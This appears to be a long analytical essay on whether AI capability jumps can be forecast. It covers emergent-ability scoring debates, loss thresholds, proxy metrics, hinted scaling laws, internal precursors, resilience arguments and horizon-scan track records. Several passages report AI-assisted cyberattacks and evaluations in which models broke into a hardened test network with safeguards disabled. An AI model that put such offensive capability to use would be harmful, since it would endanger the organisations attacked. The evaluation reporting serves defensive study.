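By definition, smaller models don't show an emergent ability, so their scores can't reveal it. The argument doesn't rule out other warning signs, though its supporters sometimes conclude that it does.

The research on chance suggests that repeated training runs could give some warning of a new ability. Zhao and colleagues found that a group of successful runs often appears at model sizes well below the size at which a typical model succeeds. If 5% of runs at some size have the ability, a single run will probably not show it, but 60 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one success. A laboratory could afford this many runs only with small models, and it would need to know which ability to test for.

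Developers also know what they are trying to achieve. OpenAI set out to make o1 better at reasoning, so an outsider with access to the project could have predicted that it would probably solve harder mathematics problems, even without foreseeing o3's score on the puzzles.

Public measurements gave reason to expect much stronger computer attack skills in AI models, though not as soon as they came. Britain's AI Security Institute had tracked these skills since 2023 and called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving fast. The institute measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months,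 and that by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

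## The view that jumps can be forecast from measurements

An ability can improve steadily for a long time before any benchmark score rises. Some researchers conclude that jumps are foreseeable, because anyone who measures the right quantity, in small models or early in a training run, can predict an ability while the benchmark score is still near zero. On this view, the emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued surprised people mainly because researchers had scored the smaller models too crudely.

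### How steady progress can look like a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this case with arithmetic. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is p¹⁰.

| Chance that a token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Answers wholly right |
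|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The last column stays near zero at first and then jumps from 11% to 90%, but the number of wrong tokens starts falling steadily much earlier.

The same arithmetic can produce a forecast. A model's error on a token is −ln p, so p equals e^(−error), and accuracy on the ten-token answer is e^(−10 × error). If the error on these tokens is 0.22 in a small model and the trend points to 0.05 in a larger one, accuracy should rise from 11% to about 60%. But the forecaster needs the error on these particular tokens, and an ordinary scaling law gives only the average error over all text.

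Small tests make the problem worse. A model with p = 0.50 answers about one question in a thousand correctly, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten and seem to lack the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens separated each answer from the right one, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They then created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsher scoring rule.

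The jump in accuracy still matters. A ten-digit account number with one wrong digit is useless, so a bank would care about the last column of the table. Partial credit also doesn't always flatten the curve. If each digit of a three-digit answer is a separate guess, GPT-3's results on addition imply that it got at most 22% of digits right below 6 billion parameters, 43% at 13 billion and 93% at 175 billion. A tester would take 43% of digits more seriously than the 8% of whole answers that the 13-billion-parameter model got right, but the rise from 43% to 93% is still large.

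The argument also explains little of the jump on ARC-AGI-3. A gentler scoring rule would add points only on levels that a model finishes slowly, and the leading models probably lose most of their points on levels they never finish.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained under better scoring. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested copies saved during training on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the training loss (the model's prediction error) fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On these, all three models stayed at the level of guessing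 until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores climbed.

For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right option. This continuous measure stayed flat until the same threshold. They did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems, where an answer must match exactly and the argument about scoring is strongest.

Du and colleagues' results also cast doubt on one of the smooth curves in the earlier work. Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappear by switching to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives 25% to each of four options scores 0.75, while one that is certain of a wrong option scores 2. A model can therefore improve its score just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers. Du and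 colleagues saw the score fall in this way before the threshold, but it was still no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving each option equal probability.

If forecasters know the loss at which a capability appears, they can estimate how large a model must be to reach it. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of training text, a family of models follows L = 1.7 + A/N^0.3, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and A is a constant. If the model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.5, reaching a threshold of 2.2 means shrinking the second term from 0.8 to 0.5, which takes a model about 4.8 times as large. A developer could then use its plans for building larger models to predict when it will reach the threshold.

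But forecasters can locate a threshold only after some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, and all of them scored close to chance on the four difficult benchmarks. A forecaster with only those models would have had no sign of a threshold at 2.2. The figure also depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, so it does not carry over to another company's models.

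Broader surveys suggest that irregular scaling is common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, more often than not, benchmark scores follow no predictable scaling law, even when the training and validation data stay the same. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably, and concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it.

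### Who is measuring

A measure that changes smoothly gives a regulator no warning unless somebody is already tracking it. Counting wrong digits is easy only for someone who has thought of testing addition, has written the questions, and can run them on a series of smaller models. After a jump, a researcher can try one measure after another (BIG-Bench alone has 39) until a smooth one turns up. A curve found that way shows that a warning was possible in principle, but not that anyone would have picked that curve in advance.

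OpenAI's measurements illustrate the gap between what insiders and outsiders can see. In November 2026, the company's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI companies use perplexity as a common measure of progress, and published OpenAI's figures. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI had tracked it privately since at least 2019. On the company's unpublished code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of 2.7. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. For most of the time OpenAI was tracking perplexity, a regulator outside the company could not have followed the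 curve, and even an insider had no obvious way to know beforehand that models would begin solving open problems at a loss of 0.76.

The measure also doesn't capture what developers add after initial training. According to The Rupture Brief, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference in scores came from later training. Kaplan added that each company tests on its own code, so the companies' figures are not comparable.

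### Measuring what weak models partly know

Recent methods look for progress on a task in models that still fail it. A model that can't solve a problem may still rate many of the right steps highly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) show a model an expert-written solution and record how highly the model rated each of the expert's tokens. They turn these ratings into 80 statistics, called proxy metrics, such as how often the expert's token was among the model's top five. Some give more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model's prediction was uncertain.

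They first tried to rank 18 models on six hard benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They learned how to combine the statistics from four benchmarks, then predicted the ranking on the other two. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Using loss on ordinary web text instead gave a correlation of only 0.36.

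In another experiment, which came closer to forecasting, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with saved copies from throughout its training, to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The proxy's typical error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, against 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. The proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, but its largest error was 7 points, while each of the other two forecasts was off by 13 on at least one test. The tests were fairly easy, and the result comes from a single model.

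Another approach is to help the weak models. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) reveal part of a worked solution and see how much of it a model needs before it succeeds. They found that accuracy rises along an S-shaped curve in the quantity

a × C + b × H + c

where C is the logarithm of training compute and H the size of the hint. A larger hint therefore has roughly the same effect as more compute, at a fixed rate of exchange. The researchers fit the curve to small models with hints, then set H to zero and C to the size of the model they want to predict.

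A forecast with hints used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 points of the model's score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. From the two smallest models of one family, the ordinary method predicted a score near 100% for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

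Chance variation between training runs also matters. Van Adrichem and colleagues needed several runs at most model sizes to get their best results on GSM8K. With a single run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that a single run can be misleading about what models of that size can do.

Both teams predicted results that already existed, so neither has yet passed the harder test of publishing a forecast for an untrained model. *Before They Can Solve* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and two universities, extends the idea to later training, the source of many recent jumps. The researchers used records of finished coding agents' successful work to judge which partly trained models would make good agents. Across ten pairs of models, their rankings agreed closely with the later results. The method could help a developer choose where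 to spend money, but it requires records from agents that can already do the work.

### Boundaries fitted across many models

Outsiders can make more use of Zhang, Jin and colleagues' (2026) *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, which relies on benchmark scores from about 7,000 models. For each amount of initial training compute, the researchers estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. The boundary describes what a good developer can achieve with that much compute, including the gains from later training. At 10²⁴ operations, for example, the boundary on an instruction-following test was 83%.

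To test whether such boundaries last, they fitted each one to the models of one period and checked it against the models of the next. If a boundary still holds, about 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

The clearest exception was difficult mathematics. With size held at 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods rather than larger models must account for most of the change in mathematics, and a forecast from compute alone would have missed it. The method was least reliable where progress was fastest. Zhang and colleagues also tested each boundary only at levels of compute that earlier models had covered, so its stability is weak evidence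 of how the first model of a new size will perform.

A regulator could still use the boundary as an alarm. If 10% of new models exceed a boundary that only 2% should exceed, developers have probably found a better method, and someone should find out what it is. The alarm would detect a jump soon after it happened rather than forecast it, but the regulator wouldn't need any company's permission to use it. It would also require relatively little testing, because Zhang and colleagues could recover nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the evaluation budget.

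### A precursor inside the model

Developers who can inspect a model during training may get an earlier signal. Baherwani and colleagues found two attention heads that enable a model to copy repeated strings. The head that attends to the previous token tends to form first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested whether the appearance of this head could predict when copying would begin.

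Howe trained 30 small two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language containing repeated passages. Copying appeared abruptly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a model's score for previous-token attention reached 0.10. The models learned to copy in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the alarms came a median of 975 steps before copying, or about 15% of training.

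This counts as a forecast because of its lead time. An alarm based on training loss ranked the models just as well, but it sounded only 50 steps ahead, when the jump was already under way. Howe used half the models to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the jump for all 15 of the others. The gain in precision is real but modest, since always guessing step 6,500 would never have been wrong by more than about 900 steps.

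Howe also checked for false alarms by training 15 models that could not learn to copy, ten because their text contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule before applying it to two new sets of ten models, one with a wider network and sparser repetition and the other with a new language. The interval was right for all ten models in the first set and nine in the second, again without false alarms.

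Howe then designed a "trap" language to make the rule fail. In this language the previous token helps to predict the next one, so previous-token attention is useful to a model whether or not it ever learns to copy. Howe trained ten models on a version from which they could not learn copying, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten.

The fix was to require both previous-token attention and a slight improvement in copying at the same time. Either signal alone could give false alarms, though those from the second were brief and occasional. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the trap language or the original one. For the ten trap-language models that did learn to copy, it also correctly predicted the order in which they learned, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

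The fixed interval of 975 steps did not hold in another experiment. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters, the gap between alarm and ability grew by a factor of 2.27. Halving the amount of text per step had a similar effect. The ratio between the alarm step and the step at which the ability appeared was much steadier. Across 80 runs, the first was typically 84% of the second, so Howe changed the forecast to 1.19 times the alarm step. An alarm at step 5,000, for example, predicts copying at about step 5,950. Howe again fixed the rule in advance, and it was right for all five models in a new test.

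If the same ratio held for a large model that acquired an ability on day 60 of its training, the warning would come on about day 50. Ten days is enough time for a company to pause a run or prepare tests, but not for a legislature to act.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects that debates about metrics and loss thresholds overlook the nature of neural networks, whose abilities come from the interaction of huge numbers of simple parts and can't be worked out from the parts alone. Havlík cites evidence that changing one starting parameter by a ten-billionth can alter the trained network as much as choosing new values for all of them. This makes it hopeless to calculate from the starting values when an ability will appear. But Howe didn't need to make that calculation, just as a weather forecaster can track a storm that has begun to form without being able to predict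 it months ahead.

### What a forecaster needs to know first

The trap language shows how much knowledge Howe's method requires. Researchers had already worked out how small transformers copy, so Howe knew which head to watch and how to build models that would never learn the skill. For most abilities that worry governments, nobody knows the precursor. A frontier developer also typically has one large training run, not 30, and no comparable models in which the ability is blocked. Howe also warns that, in separate experiments on image recognition, an alarm tuned to avoid false alarms stopped working when the training method changed.

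The other methods need less knowledge of a model's internals, but all of them start from a test that somebody has already written.

| Method | What must exist beforehand | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | A test with known answers | Smaller models of the same family |
| Loss threshold | A model that has already crossed it | The developer's training loss |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions | The model's token probabilities, and saved copies to forecast a run |
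| Hints | Worked solutions | A series of smaller models |
| Capability boundary | Scores from many earlier models | Public scores and estimates of compute |
| Internal precursor | A known mechanism and blocked runs | The inside of the model during training |

These requirements get harder to meet as models improve. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become more difficult to write problems that have verified solutions and that the best models can't already solve. Outsiders already had no adequate score of Claude Mythos Preview's attack skill to extrapolate from.

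Forecasters can therefore use measurements to predict a date with a margin of error, the hardest level of foresight, but only after somebody has named the ability, which is the middle level. A horizon-scanning panel might name it, and experts could then write the test and its solutions. They would usually still need a developer to run that test on its unreleased models before they could predict the date of the next jump.

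## The view that resilience matters more than foresight

Some scholars doubt that governments should rely on predictions of specific capabilities. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Nordmann (2007) distrusts speculation about future technology and wants people to examine existing technologies and promises. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly, but they would put much more effort into resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks.

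### The "if and then" argument

Nordmann was criticising scholars who debated whether nanotechnology would let people live forever or read each other's thoughts. He found the same sequence in many of these debates. For life extension it runs as follows:

1. Somebody describes a possibility. Medicine might one day stop people from ageing.
2. They add what would follow. If doctors could do this, withholding it might amount to murder.
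3. They drop the "if" and treat the consequence as a problem that exists now.
4. They demand action. Anyone who questions the research is already complicit in people's deaths.

Nordmann objects to dropping the "if" from the conditional statement, not to the statement itself. Without the "if", a remote possibility seems as urgent as a fact, even though nobody has shown that it is likely.

Careless extrapolation has the same effect. According to the minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients with brain implants could transmit 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and at a similar rate of progress might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the patients were spelling out words by concentrating on a screen, and that no existing trend led from there to transmitting thoughts. A forecaster who extends a benchmark curve to cover a different ability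 makes the same mistake.

He also considers ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists discussed machines that read minds, surgeons were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods. He contrasts these debates with the one about global warming. In that debate, people first became convinced that the trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

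One of Nordmann's examples is hard to defend now that AI models solve open mathematical problems. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could be false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann complained that this meant studying the consequences of something that "remains incredible". He was right that a future can be possible without being likely. But sorting futures into credible and incredible ones is itself a kind of forecasting, and Nordmann did it without giving probabilities that anyone could check.

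He also suggested the more practical test of asking whether a scenario underpins research that somebody is currently funding. Most forecasts about frontier AI would pass, since companies are spending heavily to create the predicted abilities.

### Preparing without picturing the future

In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, Nordmann later extended his criticism to anticipatory governance. He thinks people can prepare without even imagining plausible futures. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power station, and pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm. They know such events can happen because similar ones have happened before.

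Trying hard to imagine the future can also distract people from the present. Nordmann argues that fracking surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from, and fracking was an old idea. He adds that looking for the right moment to steer a technology, as people do when they try to solve the Collingridge dilemma, encourages an illusion of control over history.

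Some capability jumps resemble fracking, such as those from a better harness for an old model. A panel that looked only for new models would miss them.

The comparison with pilots is also more useful for AI than it would have been ten years ago, because sudden jumps have now happened several times and an agency can rehearse for another. But a pilot knows what an engine failure does to an aircraft, while an agency rehearsing for an unnamed ability doesn't know which experts it will need or what they should protect. Nordmann's approach therefore suits another advance in a familiar field, such as hacking, better than a jump in a field where AI has not yet caused trouble.

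### Fast progress in AI, slower change in society

Kapoor and colleagues published their position in November 2026, when they announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but think the pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster and more efficient. Two of them had made an earlier version of the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

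If this view is right, failing to foresee a capability jump matters less than it seems. The jump comes before its effects, so a government that learns of a new ability on the day a company announces it still has some time to respond.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available, so a government can't rely on keeping the models from criminals or on developers training them to behave well. It needs a range of defences, and the researchers call resilience "the most neglected component today". That may be changing, as the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). But turning that money into working defences takes time, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure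 in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

The three researchers still pursue foresight. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of AI that improves itself. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

### Two defences of anticipation

Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, replies that Nordmann's idea of anticipation is too narrow. Anticipation can mean predicting what will happen, planning how to reach a goal, or exploring what could happen. Urueña defends a critical use, in which a broad group of people examine the futures that others promise or fear and debate whether they are plausible and desirable. People who do this are less likely to treat a promised future as settled, which was Nordmann's first worry.

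Nordmann himself recommends something similar. He wants ethicists to ask how credible a technological promise is and whether the technology solves an acknowledged problem. Urueña counts this as anticipation, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. Urueña's defence doesn't help much with capability jumps, though, because critical discussion may expose a company's exaggerations but won't predict when the next jump will come.

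Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025) defends a method that looks further ahead. He considers it worthwhile when a technology is advancing rapidly, discoveries could reach the public soon, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over them. He thinks AI largely meets these conditions, and he is less confident than Narayanan and Kapoor that its effects will come slowly. He notes that by 2010, a breakthrough in predicting which links people click could go from a research conference to 700 million Facebook users within months. Companies can now deliver a new AI model to billions of people through a software update.

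Lazar limits his speculation to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can reasonably understand from what they know of present AI and institutions. Within it, he asks which features of an AI system make particular harms or benefits more likely, rather than trying to predict how everything will turn out. For instance, AI agents might remain unreliable for years, come to use a computer as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. An ethicist can study the effects of each outcome without deciding which will happen.

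However, a capability jump can move the horizon. Lazar says that before reasoning models, one could plausibly argue that language models had a built-in limit, because they spent the same computation on every token and tended to continue with a wrong approach. Someone who accepted that argument in early 2024 would probably have placed o3's results that December beyond the horizon.

The method did better on hacking. In April 2025, Lazar listed a decisive change in the balance between cyberattack and defence among the possible effects of AI within the horizon, but he gave no date or probability. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply about 17 months later.

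### How much warning a defence needs

Resilience can replace foresight only if defenders can prepare before they know which ability is coming, or can finish preparing soon enough after it arrives. Suppose a defence takes D months to build, and W months pass between the first public sign of an ability and its widespread misuse. Defenders then have to start at least

D − W

months before that first sign, which requires a forecast. If D is smaller than W, they can wait and see.

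If W is five months, a company that needs three months to restrict access to its network doesn't need a forecast. A hospital group that needs three years to replace its old computers must start 31 months before anyone sees the ability. If it could cut the work to two years, it would need 12 months less warning. Faster replacement would also help against threats that nobody had forecast, which is a strong argument for investing in resilience.

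### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combined software designed for testing an organisation's own defences with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. The resulting agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and they cost little to run. Within minutes they could find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

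The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is good evidence for the resilience view, because an organisation that had followed the ordinary advice would have been largely safe without predicting anything about AI.

But the NCSC can report only the attacks that somebody notices. It described these AI tools as "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, and warned that future ones might be stealthier. If some attackers already have quieter methods, its sample makes ordinary defences look better than they are. Cybersecurity is also a favourable case for resilience, because defenders have learned from decades of attacks by people. An examination board has no comparable set of tested measures to use when a model can suddenly answer its essay questions.

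*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. On 3 November the NCSC warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. Officials said at the time that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the growing number of software flaws being found. Three weeks later the agency dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so it had apparently taken weeks to recognise the rise. Such delays reduce the time left to respond, which a wait-and-see policy depends on.

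A test published a week later raised doubts about how long ordinary practice will be enough. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the notable result had been that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded against a small, weakly defended network.

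Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, the network had no security staff to respond, one Windows protection was off, and a configuration mistake gave the models more access than AISI intended. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

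The test also gives a rough value for W. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that open models trail the leading ones by an estimated four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. GPT-6 Astra was already setting records on ARC-AGI-3 on 2 September, so with that lag an open model could match Astra between January and March. AISI published its result on 1 December, which left defenders one to three months. Attackers who buy resold access to the leading models don't have to wait, unless the safeguards stop them.

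Organisations can put some defences in place in that time. The NCSC told them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to install security updates within hours instead of days. It also said that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The basic advice is old, but the NCSC had to know what the new models could do before it could say how fast organisations must now follow it.

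Defences that are slow to put in place still require a forecast, and the NCSC makes forecasts as well as promoting good practice. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) projects the threat to 2028. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in resilience. A water company that needs three years to replace its control systems may have received that warning too late.

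## How often horizon scans have been right

Horizon scans are meant to give years of warning, which is necessary when a defence takes years to build. Conservationists have published a scan every year since 2009 and bioengineers published two between 2017 and 2020, so anyone can now compare the early lists with later events. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, note that hardly anyone has tried. The few existing checks suggest that panels are good at identifying topics but much worse at predicting timing. Most of these checks leave out developments the panels missed.

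### From 70 issues to 20

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, describe the procedure in detail. Their 2017 scan covered the engineering of living things and had seven steps:

1. Each of 27 participants from Britain and the United States wrote short summaries of two to five issues, after asking colleagues for ideas. The organisers merged duplicates, which left 70 issues, and removed the names.
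2. Participants privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for "suitability", a mixture of plausibility, novelty and likely impact over the next 20 years or so. They also noted whether they had heard of it before.
3. The organisers converted the scores to Z scores and ranked the issues by their averages.
4. They cut the list roughly in half, but let participants rescue issues they wanted to discuss. The shortlist had 34 issues.
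5. Two or three participants, usually not specialists in the subject, looked for evidence for and against each one.
6. The group discussed all 34 at a workshop in Cambridge in November 2016, and everyone privately scored them again.
7. The 20 highest-scoring issues became the final list, after the group merged two and dropped one, on connecting brains to machines, as off the subject.

The Z score corrects for the fact that some people give higher marks than others:

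Z = (score − the participant's average score) / the participant's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely a participant's scores are spread. Suppose one participant's scores average 400 with a standard deviation of 200, and she gives an issue 700. Her Z score is (700 − 400) / 200 = 1.5. A more generous colleague, whose scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 60, gives the same issue 790, which is also a Z score of 1.5. Their raw scores differ by 90 points, but both rated the issue 1.5 standard deviations above their own average.

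The organisers also tried to control how broad the issues were, because broad issues tend to score well but don't help people make decisions. They circulated one example written at five levels of breadth. Research with both beneficial and harmful uses was too broad, a single symposium about it was too narrow, and changes in the regulation of experiments that give pathogens new abilities were about right.

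Participants agreed only slightly about what belonged on the list. Their first-round scores had a Kendall's W of 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Wintle and colleagues call this agreement substantial, and it is certainly too high to be due to chance. But the typical correlation between two participants' rankings was 0.11, so another group of 27 people might well have chosen a different 20 issues.

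### What changed in 2020

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues repeated the exercise with 38 participants from six continents, half of them new. They began with 83 issues, shortlisted 41 and again finished with 20. The list differed greatly from the earlier one, and they attributed this to the new participants, a wider definition of bioengineering and three years of research.

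They also added devil's advocates, secretly instructing two participants to propose more speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing opinion at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final 20, a much higher success rate than the other participants had. This matters for capability jumps because a panel that follows its ordinary instincts is likely to drop anything that sounds improbable.

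Discussion changed many minds. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 in the first round of scoring. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation worked, but it could equally mean that a few people were persuasive. The organisers published everyone's anonymous scores, so a researcher could test this by checking whether the first-round favourites or the final choices fared better in later years.

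### Fifteen conservation issues, ten years later

The bioengineering scans borrowed their method from conservation, where it began after the field failed to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, recall that conservationists had not discussed these costs, which became apparent only much later. Both authors thought the community could have foreseen them if anyone had been looking.

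In 2009 a panel narrowed 61 proposed issues to 15 for *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010* (Sutherland, Clout and colleagues). Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reviewed those 15 issues in *Ten years on* (2019). Five had major effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three, or one in five, had not emerged.

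Some of these warnings came early enough to be useful. Of the conservation organisations surveyed in 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics. Kemp and colleagues estimate that the scans identified microplastics and synthetic meat about six years before they caught the public's attention. The scans have a budget of only £9,000 a year, so they don't need many successes to justify the cost.

The result of 11 major or moderate effects out of 15 is still hard to interpret. The reviewers looked at published research, counted mentions in journals and the news, and scored each topic's change in importance, so a topic could score well by attracting attention. Synthetic meat was among the five top-rated topics in 2019, although no country allowed its sale until Singapore did in December 2020. The review also covered only the issues the panel chose. If the 46 rejected proposals grew in importance just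 as often, the months of scoring and discussion did not improve on the original suggestions.

The panel also did not attach dates or probabilities to its topics. The 2009 scan meets the middle level of foresight for microplastics because it describes them in some detail, including how the particles might poison animals that filter their food from seawater. But a reader could not have learned from it whether the problem would become prominent in 2012 or 2030.

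### Ninety-two species and a deadline

A scan of invasive species gives a cleaner test, since a species either arrives in a country or doesn't. In 2013 experts considered 591 species not yet established in Great Britain and listed 92 that seemed likely to arrive within ten years, settle and harm wildlife. Peyton, Rorke and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach* that 31 of the 92 had arrived by 2023. These included 12 of the experts' top 20 and 19 of the other 72.

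| Rank in 2013 | Species listed | Arrived by 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 11–20 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| *Top 20 together* | *20* | *12* | *60%* |
| 21–92 | 72 | 19 | 26% |

Species in the top 20 were therefore more than twice as likely to arrive as those ranked lower, but nearly all of that difference came from the top ten. Species ranked 11 to 20 were barely more likely to arrive than the rest, so the experts were very good at identifying the most obvious threats but had little idea how to rank the others.

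They were also too confident. They rated each species' chance of arrival from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Of the 46 species rated 5, only 22 arrived. A reader who took "very likely" to mean a 90% chance would have expected about 41.

A simple rule based on earlier sightings would have matched much of the panel's success. Naturalists had recorded 19 of the 31 arrivals in Britain before 2013, though those species hadn't settled. Peyton and colleagues estimate that a listed species had a 52% chance of arriving if it had been recorded in Britain before and a 23% chance if it hadn't. Someone who chose only from the listed species with earlier British records would therefore have been right about half the time, which is close to the experts' 60% for their top 20 but well below their 90% for their top ten.

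The count of arrivals is also imperfect. It includes one lionfish that was seen but not caught. People also look harder for species on a published list, which inflates the number of hits. But border controls may have kept some listed species out, and those are counted as false alarms.

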